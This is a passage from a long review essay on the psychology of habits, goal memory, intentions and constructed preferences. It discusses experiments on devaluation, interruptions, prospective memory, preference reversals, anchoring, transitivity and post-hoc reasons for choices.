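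Jan De Houwer, a psychologist who doubts much of the evidence for habits, suggested that for these people, eating popcorn may be a valued part of going to the cinema. Wood and colleagues reply that they would then have reported liking the stale popcorn more, which they did not. This reply is not decisive, because people can enjoy munching something during a film without liking the taste. The effect of changing hands is harder for De Houwer to explain, because the outing was otherwise the same. However, eating awkwardly may also have made people notice how bad the popcorn was.

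### Why laboratories struggle to create habits

If repetition links a cue to an action, practice should strengthen that link, and experimenters should be able to create one. Tricomi and colleagues seemed to do this in 2009. People learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had practiced for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had practiced for three days kept pressing.

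De Wit and colleagues then failed five times to produce a habit through extra practice, including twice with Tricomi's task. In another experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each warning signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist was safe. The group with more practice was no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist.

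The contingency test has done no better. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments. Students saw a shape on a screen and could press a key once a second. A press earned coins 60% of the time, and not pressing earned nothing, so ΔP was 0.6. Over three days, students in the first experiment practised with one shape for 48 minutes and with another for 12. Then, without warning, coins began to arrive 90% of the time when they did not press, which made ΔP −0.3.

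Before the change, the 50 students included in the analysis pressed in about 90% of the available seconds. Afterwards, they pressed in 38% for the more practised shape and 36% for the less practised one. In the second experiment, people were slower to give up and still pressed more than 60% of the time, but the amount of practice again made no difference.

Two teams that failed to replicate Tricomi's experiment concluded that a single day of training had been enough to form a habit, because most participants did not adjust after either one day or three. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the snacks had never lost their value. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat the snacks they earned, so they might have been saving them for later, or pressing keys because they were bored.

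Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money as the reward and devalued one outcome by making it lose participants money instead of earning it. Most of the 107 students now adjusted their responses, whether they had practised for one day or three. Those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. In the two earlier teams' data, people also appeared to act more habitually when the devaluation had worked less well on them. Someone who keeps pressing for a snack because she still wants it is acting on a goal, even if the experimenter records a habit.

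Eder and Dignath describe a lemonade experiment that supports the same conclusion. A symbol that people had learned to associate with a particular lemonade made them work harder for it. After the experimenters added something foul-tasting to the drink, the symbol lost this effect if people had to drink the lemonade they earned straight away. If they could take the bottles with them, the effect came back in the second half of the test.

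These failures do not show that people lack habits. Rebar estimates that a habit takes around two months of daily repetition to form, with a very wide range, and laboratories cannot reproduce years of repetition in the same setting. Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020), in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, avoided this problem by testing a habit that people already had, going on green and stopping on red. Students had to press a key at one colored light and hold back at another. They did worse when green meant stop and red meant go than when the colors had their usual meanings, but swapping blue and purple made no such difference. Feedback on their performance removed the effect only when it was combined with a cash incentive.

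### Habits that appear only when people hurry

Perhaps people in these experiments do form habits but have time to overrule them. *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues, 2019) tested this by controlling how long people had to prepare. Over four days, 22 participants completed 4,000 trials, pressing a particular key for each of four unfamiliar symbols. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. Participants learned the new arrangement in about 44 trials, hardly more than the 40 they needed when they had barely practised the old one, so at this stage there was no sign of a habit.

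Next, participants had to press a key in time with the last of four tones, and the symbol appeared anywhere from 0 to 1.2 seconds before that tone. When they had less than about 300 milliseconds to respond to the symbol, they could only guess. Between 300 and 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the old key. With more time, they mostly pressed the new one. After minimal practice, they pressed the old key no more often than chance, however much time they had.

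Hardwick and colleagues explain the pattern with two processes that start together. The habitual response is ready first, and the goal-directed response replaces it once that is ready, so the person makes whichever response is prepared when the tone sounds. This model fitted the data better than one without a habit for 17 of the 22 participants. It implies that a cue can prepare an action without starting it, much as the sight of a handle seems to prepare a hand, so a person could have a strong habit for years without ever being seen acting on it.

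Several teams have since repeated the finding, but it depends on what the experimenters change. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (*Does time pressure reveal habits?*, 2026) gave two groups the same 1,440 training trials over six days. For one group, they then reversed some of the correct responses, as Hardwick and colleagues had done. This group often gave the old responses when they had to hurry, but the rate fell by 28 percentage points when they had the most time. The other group had to stop responding for a reward that had lost its value. They held back on about 83% of these trials even at the shortest preparation times, and held back no more often with extra time.

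When Rafei and colleagues accounted for how often people responded to rewards that still had value, they found slightly more habit under time pressure, but the effect was much smaller than with reversed keys. Participants' score on a test of which reward went with which picture also fell from 93% to 79% over the week, and those who remembered less tended to make more slips. Time pressure therefore brings out an old link between a cue and a response quite reliably, but it is much less clear that it makes people ignore what an outcome is worth.

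The woman making breakfast rarely has to decide in half a second, as these participants did, but she has more to distract her. Wood and colleagues note that people in laboratory studies usually have two or three possible responses, a reason to choose correctly and nothing else to think about. The woman has the radio on, and her slower, goal-directed process may not interrupt the habit even when there is plenty of time for it to do so.

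### Do habits serve goals after all?

A professor walks up to the entrance he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it. Wood and colleagues argue that the familiar route cues the familiar turn, and that he consults his goal only when he reaches the barrier. On the opposing view, he still has a goal of using the old door, and it briefly outweighs his goal of using the new one.

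In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020) argue instead that habitual behaviour responds to changes in a goal's value and the person's chance of reaching it. They say it responds slowly because people pay less attention to the consequences of a routine. They think a habit that continues long after it stops serving its original goal has probably come to serve a different one.

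Wood and colleagues object that nobody could refute the idea that hidden goals drive habits, because a defender could always propose another goal however many the experimenters ruled out. They also cite evidence against it. In one experiment, frequent runners recognized words such as "jogging" faster after a subliminal glimpse of the places where they usually ran, but not after a glimpse of their own reasons for running. The reasons did have an effect on occasional runners. In another experiment, hungry people practised choosing carrots when they saw an abstract image. Later, when they could have M&Ms instead, they stuck with carrots more often if the image was on the screen. The image is unlikely to have changed how much they wanted chocolate, although it might have reminded them of what the experimenters had asked for.

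The objection holds against the general claim that every habit has some goal behind it, but not against specific guesses about what that goal is. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues guessed that people who kept pressing still wanted the snack, tested this, and found good support for it. Defenders of habits can also explain away contrary evidence, because when people adjust to a devalued outcome, it is always possible to say that they had a habit and suppressed it.

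De Houwer and others found that well-practiced participants readily changed their responses once they learned that the old ones no longer earned points. Wood and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that participants responded more slowly on the items meant to produce habits, as if they first had to suppress an old response. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a reply from De Houwer's side, calls this reanalysis misleading and maintains that a more detailed one favors an explanation based on goals. Hardwick's experiment is better evidence for suppressed habits because participants in it actually made the old responses.

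If habits and goals rely on separate systems, something that interferes with pursuing goals should leave habits intact. Wood and colleagues report that people who had tired themselves by doing everyday tasks with their non-dominant hand performed more of their habits, whether those habits helped or hindered their goals. They make a similar case for stress, but *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (2025) found no shift toward habit after acute stress.

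Habitual and goal-directed control can be separate and still interact. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), people had 600 milliseconds to respond in a task where a practised sequence sometimes helped and sometimes hindered them. At least half of them seemed to adjust the influence of the habit according to whether it suited the goal. In *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulated robot in which a single network produced either habitual or goal-directed movements, depending on whether the signal it received took account of a goal. A difference in behaviour therefore does not prove that the brain has two complete systems.

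Part of the dispute may come from asking about different outcomes of the same action. Eder and Dignath imagine Tom, who has a beer every evening after work. He would open it even if he were not thirsty and did not want to get drunk, so the beer's immediate effects do not control what he does. But he drinks it as part of relaxing at home, which he does want to do. The woman's mornings could work the same way. Wanting breakfast might get her into the kitchen, where the kettle, the fridge and last night's pan then cue one action after another. She would then consult a goal for very few of her actions, even though all of them depended on it.

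## How goals fade from memory and return with cues

If the woman wonders halfway through cooking whether to make toast as well, she has to recall her goal of having breakfast before she can consult it.

Early computer models of thinking made this easy by keeping goals in a stack, where the newest goal sat on top and controlled behaviour. When a goal required a subgoal, the program put the subgoal on top. After achieving the subgoal, the program removed it, and the older goal was on top again, unchanged. The woman would put "heat the pan" on top of "cook the eggs", then return to "cook the eggs" when the pan was hot.

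In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) argue that researchers studying how people break problems into parts first adopted the stack, which assumes a perfect memory for goals, so that they would not have to model memory too. Other psychologists later treated the assumption as a theory of how the mind works. John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, whose program ACT-R had a stack, said they were not "particularly sanguine" about it. People also make mistakes that a perfect stack would rule out, such as taking their copies and leaving the original in the photocopier.

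### Goals as ordinary memories

On Altmann and Trafton's account, people keep goals in the same memory as everything else. Each goal has a level of activation, and when people ask themselves what they are doing, the most active goal comes to mind. The activation of a goal is

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the activation, T is the number of seconds since the person formed the goal, n is the number of times they have retrieved it in that time, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each retrieval raises m, and m falls as time passes, quickly at first and then more slowly.

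Altmann and Trafton assume that someone who concentrates on a goal can retrieve it ten times a second. Suppose a woman decides to post a letter on her way to work and concentrates on this for 1.5 seconds, retrieving the goal 15 times (n = 15). She might then stop thinking about it, or think of it for half a second every half minute, which adds five retrievals each time.

| Time since she formed the goal | Activation if she leaves it alone | Activation if she rehearses it |
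|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | ln(15/√1.5) = 2.51 | ln(15/√1.5) = 2.51 |
| 1 minute | ln(15/√60) = 0.66 | ln(25/√60) = 1.17 |
| 5 minutes | ln(15/√300) = −0.14 | ln(65/√300) = 1.32 |

In this model, a goal whose activation is below 0 does not come to mind without help. If she leaves the letter alone, the goal's activation falls to 0 after 225 seconds, a little under four minutes. These figures are rough because the formula treats retrievals as evenly spread over time, so it overestimates the activation of a goal that she thought about only at the start.

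Goals also interfere with one another. They fade gradually, so goals that a person has already achieved or given up are still in memory when she tries to recall the current one. Altmann and Trafton call the expected activation of the most active old goal the interference level. Because activation also fluctuates at random, a person sometimes retrieves an old goal even when the current one is usually more active. She might go back to the fridge for milk that is already on the counter.

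A new goal therefore needs strengthening, which takes time. But strengthening it too much makes it interfere more with the next goal. Altmann and Trafton calculate that if a new goal arrives every seven seconds, one to two seconds of attention to each is about right. Half a second is too little to keep a goal available until the next one arrives, and three seconds makes the old goals so strong that the current one hardly stands out.

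Once a person has set a goal aside, newer goals are more active, and the old goal needs a cue to bring it back. The cue works only if the person had it in mind together with the goal beforehand. For example, a pan can remind someone to cook eggs if she was looking at it when she decided to cook them. People who make an if-then plan create such a link deliberately. A cue can also be a thought, which makes this part of the theory hard to refute. If a goal comes back with nothing in view to prompt it, a defender of the theory can always suppose that a passing thought did so.

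Some evidence seems to favor a special memory for goals. People recognize words from a set of instructions faster if they expect to carry out the instructions than if they expect to watch someone else do it. Altmann and Trafton reply that participants had two seconds to rehearse before the test, which could be enough to strengthen an ordinary memory. People can also be slow to return to a goal they have just abandoned. Altmann and Trafton have no explanation for this, since in their model a recent goal should be easier to retrieve, but they point out that a goal stack does not explain it either.

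### A test with the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, people move disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, they must first work out where to put the next largest, and so on down to the smallest. They therefore form several goals that they cannot carry out until later.

Altmann and Trafton built a simulation of their account and compared it with data from an earlier experiment by Anderson and colleagues. On problems with four disks, people took 9.7 seconds on the first move and two to three seconds on most others. They slowed down at the ninth and thirteenth moves, when they had to plan again. The simulation takes longer at these points because it has to strengthen each new goal. It accounted for 99% of the variation in average move times with four disks and 95% with five. The five-disk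 figure fell to 52% when Altmann and Trafton stopped the simulation from retrieving old goals, so that it had to plan again from the beginning.

A simulation with a stack fits the times equally well but never makes a mistake. Altmann and Trafton's simulation does, and they used it to predict the number of mistakes people would make without adjusting it further. It took an average of 17.7 moves to solve problems that require 15, where people took 19.2, and 50.6 moves to solve problems that require 31, where people took 53.5. This is good evidence that people sometimes retrieve the wrong goal, but weaker evidence about cues, because Altmann and Trafton only assumed that seeing a disk reminds people where they meant to put it.

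### Interrupting people

In *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) tested the account on a similar puzzle, in which people rearrange five colored disks to match a picture. Twenty students planned their moves in advance. On some trials, the experimenters interrupted them after the third move with short checklists about their mood. Students took 2.65 seconds to make the fourth move without an interruption, about 4.9 seconds after a 6-second interruption, and about 6.1 seconds after an 18-second one. Their solutions were about as accurate with interruptions as without them.

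The picture stayed on the screen, so these students may have worked out the next move instead of remembering it. Hodgetts and Jones therefore hid the picture in later experiments. In one, they interrupted 27 students for nine seconds each time. The next move took 2.0 seconds without an interruption, 2.8 after a blank screen, 5.2 after some easy sums and 6.8 after a hard one. In another, students did sums between two puzzles, when they had no unfinished plan to remember, and the sums did not reliably slow them down. So the delay seems to come from retrieving the goal, not just from switching between tasks.

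Longer interruptions do not go on adding to the delay at the same rate. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, had students program a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds, the students had to stop and follow a moving symbol with the mouse for between 3 and 58 seconds. The average time they took to make their next click on the recorder closely fitted a curve:

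time in milliseconds = 1032 + 189.4 × ln(length of interruption in seconds)

This gives a delay in restarting the task of 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58. Lengthening the interruption from 13 to 58 seconds added 0.28 seconds to the delay, the same as lengthening it from 3 to 13. This may be why Gillie and Broadbent found no effect of length in an earlier study with interruptions of 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes. They also measured performance on the whole task, which can hide a one-second delay in restarting it.

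In another experiment by Monk and colleagues, each additional second of interruption added 39 milliseconds to the delay if people had to compare spoken letters, but only 11 milliseconds if they looked at a blank screen. Monk and colleagues think people rehearsed their goal while the screen was blank. Hodgetts and Jones doubt that people rehearse at all, since a blank screen still slowed their students by almost a second. Their students also spent no longer preparing when they knew a long interruption was coming. Perhaps people rehearse a little, but not well enough to stop the goal from fading. Old or new goals might also interfere, and Monk and colleagues accept that interference contributes to forgetting.

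A second paper by Hodgetts and Jones, *Contextual cues aid recovery from interruption* (2006), provides more direct evidence for cues. People resumed the puzzle faster if they could take in visual cues just before the interruption. They were slower if the experimenters changed those cues before the puzzle resumed.

However, a delay of a few seconds is much less serious than losing a goal. Even after 58 seconds away from the video recorder, people made the expected next click about 90% of the time. They also had to recover only a very small goal, which button to press next. The video recorder was on the screen when they returned, so they were unlikely to forget that they were programming it. Someone who leaves the kitchen to answer the door has no such reminder until she comes back.

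### Remembering to do something later

The woman also has to remember her letter on the way to work, when nobody will ask her about it. Psychologists call this prospective memory, which means remembering to carry out an intention at the right time. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways of doing it. In monitoring, she keeps the intention in mind or looks out for a postbox, which leaves less attention for other things. In spontaneous retrieval, she stops thinking about the letter until the sight of a postbox reminds her of it.

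Researchers can test whether a cue brings back an intention on its own by delaying the cue until people have stopped watching for it. *Thought probes during prospective memory encoding* (Scullin, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether strings of letters were words. One group also had to press the Q key if they saw a particular word, and another if they saw any word beginning with a particular letter. The cue did not appear until after 500 other items, by which time people looking for a particular word were responding no more slowly than people with no intention to remember. About three-quarters of them still pressed the key, compared with fewer than a quarter of those with the first-letter cue. Whether a cue works therefore depends on what the person is doing when it appears. People have to read a whole string to judge whether it is a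 word, but they have no reason to think about its first letter.

Cues can bring back an intention even when it is of no use at the time. McDaniel and colleagues gave people an intention and then told them they would not need it until a later task. When the researchers stopped them to ask what was on their minds, none of the 82 participants was thinking of the intention before its cue appeared. About 40% were thinking of it afterwards, so they had evidently kept it in memory.

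People can form an intention without thinking hard about it. In eight studies, Scullin and colleagues told 680 people to press Q when they saw a certain kind of item, usually the name of a fruit, and then immediately asked what was on their minds. About 43% were thinking only of something else, such as biscuits or an ex-boyfriend. When the researchers asked more specifically about the instruction, 22.5% said they had hardly thought about it. In one study, 47% reported unrelated thoughts just after explaining the instruction aloud to the experimenter.

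In the last study, 89 of the participants answered these questions and then went through 500 items before the first fruit appeared. People who had hardly thought about the instruction responded to 53% of the fruits, about the same as everyone else. The content of people's thoughts made more difference than how long they spent thinking. Those who had focused on particular fruits, such as apples, responded to 69%, while those who had thought only of fruit in general responded to 41%.

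This fits the view that people do not carefully set up goals and then keep them in mind. But the intention to press Q is trivial, and the questions about fruit may have reminded people who had not been paying attention.

### Thoughts about intentions in daily life

Researchers measure how often people think about their intentions by sending messages to people's phones at unpredictable times. *Prospective memories in the wild* (Rummel, Snijder and Kvavilashvili, 2022) used this method with 250 people, messaging them six times a day for five days. When a message arrived, people were thinking about the future 32% of the time and about the past 6% of the time. In 14% of all cases, they were either making a plan or thinking about one they had made earlier, in roughly equal shares.

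At most prompts, people were not thinking about the future at all. Of the thoughts that were about the future, 59% concerned the next 24 hours and only 5% the next year or beyond.

*Where Is My Mind…?* (Girardeau, Sperduti and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result. Its 226 participants were mind-wandering at 40% of the prompts. They were planning everyday obligations in 44% of those cases, or about 17% of all prompts.

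The two studies had different results on whether such thoughts help. Rummel and colleagues asked people to list their intentions for the next five days. People who thought about intentions more frequently completed more of those they had listed, but the effect was small. The importance of the intention and the use of reminders such as calendars or sticky notes mattered much more. The odds of completing an intention fell by about 15% for each additional day people had to wait to carry it out. Girardeau and colleagues asked people to click on a link at 3:30 every afternoon for four days, without a reminder. Only the frequency of thoughts about the past, not the future, predicted whether people remembered. However, the researchers sampled thoughts on days when people did not have to click, so they could have missed thoughts about the link.

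### How transient goals are

The claim that goals are transient is largely right about the goal a person is currently using, but much less convincing about stored goals. Within seconds of turning to something else, people are slower to resume what they were doing, and they sometimes pursue the wrong goal. But people in these studies also carried out intentions after hundreds of unrelated trials or several days, often without having kept them in mind. The studies do not show how long a goal can last, but someone can take up an ambition again after years of neglect. How stable people's life goals are is a separate question from how often they think about them.

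The phone studies count against the strongest version of the claim, that people have goals only when something in front of them calls one up. People were making or revisiting plans at about one phone prompt in seven, and Rummel and colleagues' participants traced 48% of their thoughts about the future to something in their own minds and only 35% to something around them. They may have overlooked some external cues, but probably not enough for the claim to hold.

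A critic can still reply that someone who thinks about tonight's dinner on the train is not consulting that goal.

But the experiments on cues also make it harder to treat acting on an opportunity as an alternative to acting on a goal. When the woman sees a postbox and stops to post her letter, the postbox gives her an opportunity, but it may also remind her of a goal she formed at breakfast and hasn't thought about since. Without that goal, she would probably walk past, even though an observer could describe her stopping as a simple response to the postbox.

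## How preferences and reasons are formed at and after the moment of choice

The woman can remember that she wants breakfast without knowing whether she would rather have an omelette or toast. The economists' formula compares the utility of each option, so using it means assuming that she already has a preference. Many psychologists think that people often have no preference until something makes them choose. On this view, people construct many of their preferences from whatever the question draws their attention to, instead of looking them up in a ranking they already have.

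Researchers can ask for the same preference in two ways to test whether people have a stored ranking or construct their answers. Someone with a stored ranking should give the same answer both times, apart from occasional errors, but someone who constructs an answer might not.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Consider two bets. The safe bet offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Over many plays, they would pay almost the same on average:

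safe bet: 35/36 × $4 − 1/36 × $1 = $3.86

long shot: 11/36 × $16 − 25/36 × $1.50 = $3.85

A person can reasonably prefer either bet, but someone who would rather play the safe bet should want at least as much money to give it up as to give up the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that many people who prefer the safe bet want less money for it than for the other.

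In their first experiment, 173 students chose between imaginary bets of these two kinds and took the safe bet about half the time. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. 127 of them (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Most had not been indifferent when they chose, since 65% never described a preference as "slight".

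Carelessness cannot explain these reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that if people had a single ranking and sometimes made mistakes, they should choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher about as often as they choose the long shot but price the safe bet higher. The students did the first in 42.5% of cases and the second in 3.1%. In a later experiment, 14 students received long individual instructions, made each decision three times and played for real money. Six of them priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen a safe bet, and five did so sometimes.

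Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. The safe bet needs hardly any adjustment, but the long shot needs a lot. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the chances directly. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. Making the long shot's prize relatively larger raised its price but did not affect how often people chose it. The size of the possible losses affected people's choices but not the prices they set.

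A trader could profit from this pattern. One student in the experiment with real money chose the safe bet three times out of three, but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. (The bets were those above, with 100 points in place of each dollar.) In an interview transcript, Lichtenstein and Slovic record how Lichtenstein took him through an imaginary series of trades:

1. He buys the long shot from her for 550 points.
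2. He swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers.
3. He sells her the safe bet for 401 points, one more than he said it was worth.

She now has both bets back and 149 of his points, and can start again. Economists call this a money pump. Some writers on AI use a similar argument to predict that capable artificial agents will have consistent preferences.

The student noticed at the second step that he was losing money. He agreed that his answers did not fit together, but he could not find one he wanted to change. Pricing the long shot below 400 felt wrong to him, and he still preferred to play the safe bet. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

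Real traders would find this harder, because the pump requires the student to buy the long shot at the price he named for selling it. When Lichtenstein and Slovic asked other students for buying prices, the students valued long shots at 4 cents below the average payout, compared with $3.56 above it in the first experiment, and reversals were less common. People can also stop trading once they see what is happening. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that rough methods of pricing may save enough effort to be worth the occasional mistake, as long as nobody sets out to exploit them.

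In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) described experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They tested whether preference reversals came from weak incentives, confusion, indifference or a habit of bargaining. Playing for real money did not reduce reversals. Among people who chose the safe bet, 70% of those playing for money reversed, compared with 56% of those who were not. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

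As Collins and James (2015) note, James Cox and David Grether reduced the number of preference reversals in 1996. They had people set prices in repeated auctions, where they could see what others bid and what their own bids cost them. Such experience may correct inconsistent prices, but then the market has helped form the preference that economists observe.

The gamblers all had the goal of winning money, but they seem to have lacked a settled view of how much extra prize would make up for a lower chance of winning. Similarly, the woman could know she wants a good breakfast before work but have no fixed idea of how many minutes a better one is worth.

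### Prices that depend on an arbitrary number

If people construct a preference on the spot, an irrelevant number might influence it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each one at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might really have to buy something.

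Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which they liked better, but not what either was worth in dollars.

Ariely and colleagues propose that people start with a range of acceptable prices and narrow it only when they have to. Suppose someone might pay between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If her digits are 25, so she is asked whether she would pay $25 for the average wine, she could say yes or no. If she says yes, she must also accept the rare wine at $25 and price both wines at $25 or more. Her later answers will be consistent with one another, although the first was close to arbitrary.

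The same team played an unpleasant 30-second tone to 132 people at MIT and asked how much money they would want to hear it again for various durations. People who had first considered doing so for 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. They had just heard the tone, so they knew what they were pricing, and hearing it repeatedly did not remove the effect. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec make the stronger claim that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

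Other researchers have had mixed results with these experiments. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) compares two close replications of the shopping study. Bergman and colleagues found the effect for five of six products among 116 Swedish students. Fudenberg and colleagues found it for none of six among 78 American students, who got their numbers from a computer instead of their social security cards.

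The tone experiment has caused a similar disagreement. In *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) reported that they had failed to replicate it and warned against trusting striking first results. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, on the blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones.

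Yoon and colleagues then ran their own shopping experiments with 392 students. They found clear effects, of about average size for such studies, whether the numbers came from social security cards or a computer, and whether the students were in a classroom or a laboratory. So these differences do not explain why Fudenberg's team found no effect. The effect did depend on whether the numbers were plausible prices, since $60 and $90 are equally absurd to someone who would never pay more than $15 for a computer mouse.

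Anchoring is well established. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, puts the average difference in responses to high and low anchors at 0.825 standard deviations, which is large. But it also finds that the effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number or people have a financial incentive, and both were true of the shopping study. Arbitrary numbers can probably change what people will pay, but the threefold differences in the original study are likely unusual.

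These experiments give "nebulous" a fairly precise meaning. The students had no exact dollar values for things, but they did have definite preferences between two similar things. Choosing between an omelette and toast requires only that kind of preference.

### Are people's choices really inconsistent?

Circular preferences are a bigger problem for economists than preferences that depend on how someone asks about them, because no utility function can represent circular preferences, as the example of porridge, toast and eggs showed. In 1969, Amos Tversky reported that some people's choices between gambles were circular, and hundreds of later papers cited the result.

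Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that most evidence of circular preferences fails to distinguish them from changing ones. In their example, an adviser who teaches in three different buildings meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. Her ranking of the places is consistent on any given day but changes with the building. Over many meetings, her preferences look circular because she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time.

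Another adviser prefers the alumni center to the library 90% of the time, the library to the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center to the coffee shop 70% of the time. This looks more sensible, but no mixture of consistent rankings could produce it. He can depart from each of the first two preferences at most 10% of the time, so he must hold both at least 80% of the time. Whenever he holds both, he should also prefer the alumni center to the coffee shop. The general rule, for any options x, y and z, is

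P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Jim's adviser scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit, while the other adviser scores 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds it.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 datasets from earlier studies in which many people had each made a few choices. Only four showed statistically significant violations of the rule, about as many as chance would produce. They gave more weight to studies in which the same person chose many times, and concluded that those data also mostly fit consistent rankings. They also noted that an earlier reanalysis of Tversky's experiment had left only one significant violation among his eight participants.

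Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* disputes this. It reviews six replications of Tversky's task and fits a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, which can produce circular choices. The model fitted most people's choices well, and many of those choices were circular in the way it predicted, at least when judged by what each person chose most often. Regenwetter and colleagues would reply that the choices of Jim's adviser also look circular by that measure.

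The reanalysis keeps preferences consistent at each moment only by allowing them to change from one moment to the next. The adviser's ranking of meeting places lasts only until her next class. A critic who claims that human goals are transient could therefore accept every number in the reanalysis, though the adviser could reply that her underlying goal, to avoid a long walk, never changed. The reanalysis also does not apply to reversals between choosing and pricing, which involve two kinds of question instead of three options.

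The best evidence on how consistent ordinary people's choices are comes from the Netherlands. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave 1,182 adults 25 problems in which they divided a budget between two accounts where points had different prices. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the points in that account counted. Each person received money for one of their 25 decisions.

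Suppose a woman has a budget of 100 in each of two problems. In the first, a point costs 1 in account X and 2 in account Y, and she buys 20 points in X and 40 in Y. In the second, the prices are reversed, and she buys 40 points in X and 20 in Y. At the first set of prices, her second bundle would have cost only 40 + 2 × 20 = 80, so she turned it down although she could have afforded it. At the second set of prices, she did the same with her first bundle. Her choices imply that she prefers each bundle to the other.

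Sydney Afriat proved that some utility function fits a person's choices if and only if they contain no contradictions of this kind, including ones that run through a chain of several choices. He also proposed the critical cost efficiency index to measure how bad the contradictions are. Researchers multiply all the budgets by a fraction *e* before checking what the person could have afforded, and the index is the largest *e* between 0 and 1 that removes every contradiction. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. In the example, cutting both budgets to 80 removes the contradiction because each rejected bundle is then only just affordable, so the index is 0.80.

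The Dutch participants scored 0.881 on average, which means that their budgets had to shrink by about 12% for their choices to be consistent. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version. In the Dutch sample, younger people and people with higher incomes or more education were somewhat more consistent. Among people in charge of their household's finances, those who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth after Choi and colleagues adjusted for income, education and other differences. The score therefore seems to reflect something about how people make decisions outside the experiment as well.

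Most people's choices in this task were thus fairly close to maximizing a utility function. But the index does not measure whether a choice is sensible. Someone who always puts everything into account X scores a perfect 1, even though X is often the more expensive account and the two accounts are equally likely to count. When Choi and colleagues adjusted the score to penalize such choices, the average fell to 0.733. They also note that people may appear consistent because they follow a simple rule to cope with a complicated problem.

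All 25 problems also took the same form. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students were fairly consistent when naming prices and contradicted themselves only when they switched to choosing. Ariely's account also predicts consistency, because it holds that people remember their first answer and fit later ones to it. A high consistency score is therefore good evidence against chaotic preferences, but weaker evidence that people had their preferences before the experiment.

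### Reasons that people give afterwards

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they chose something, so asking them may not reveal what they wanted. They set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 people which was the best. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. People said they had chosen for the knit or the feel of the fabric. Nobody mentioned the position, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

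Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as they would explain a stranger's, by thinking of a plausible cause. In several of their comparisons, outsiders who only read a description of the situation guessed the same reasons that participants gave for their own behaviour. On this view, when people's explanations are correct, it is often because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

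In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues examined the reasons people give for choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 trials he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

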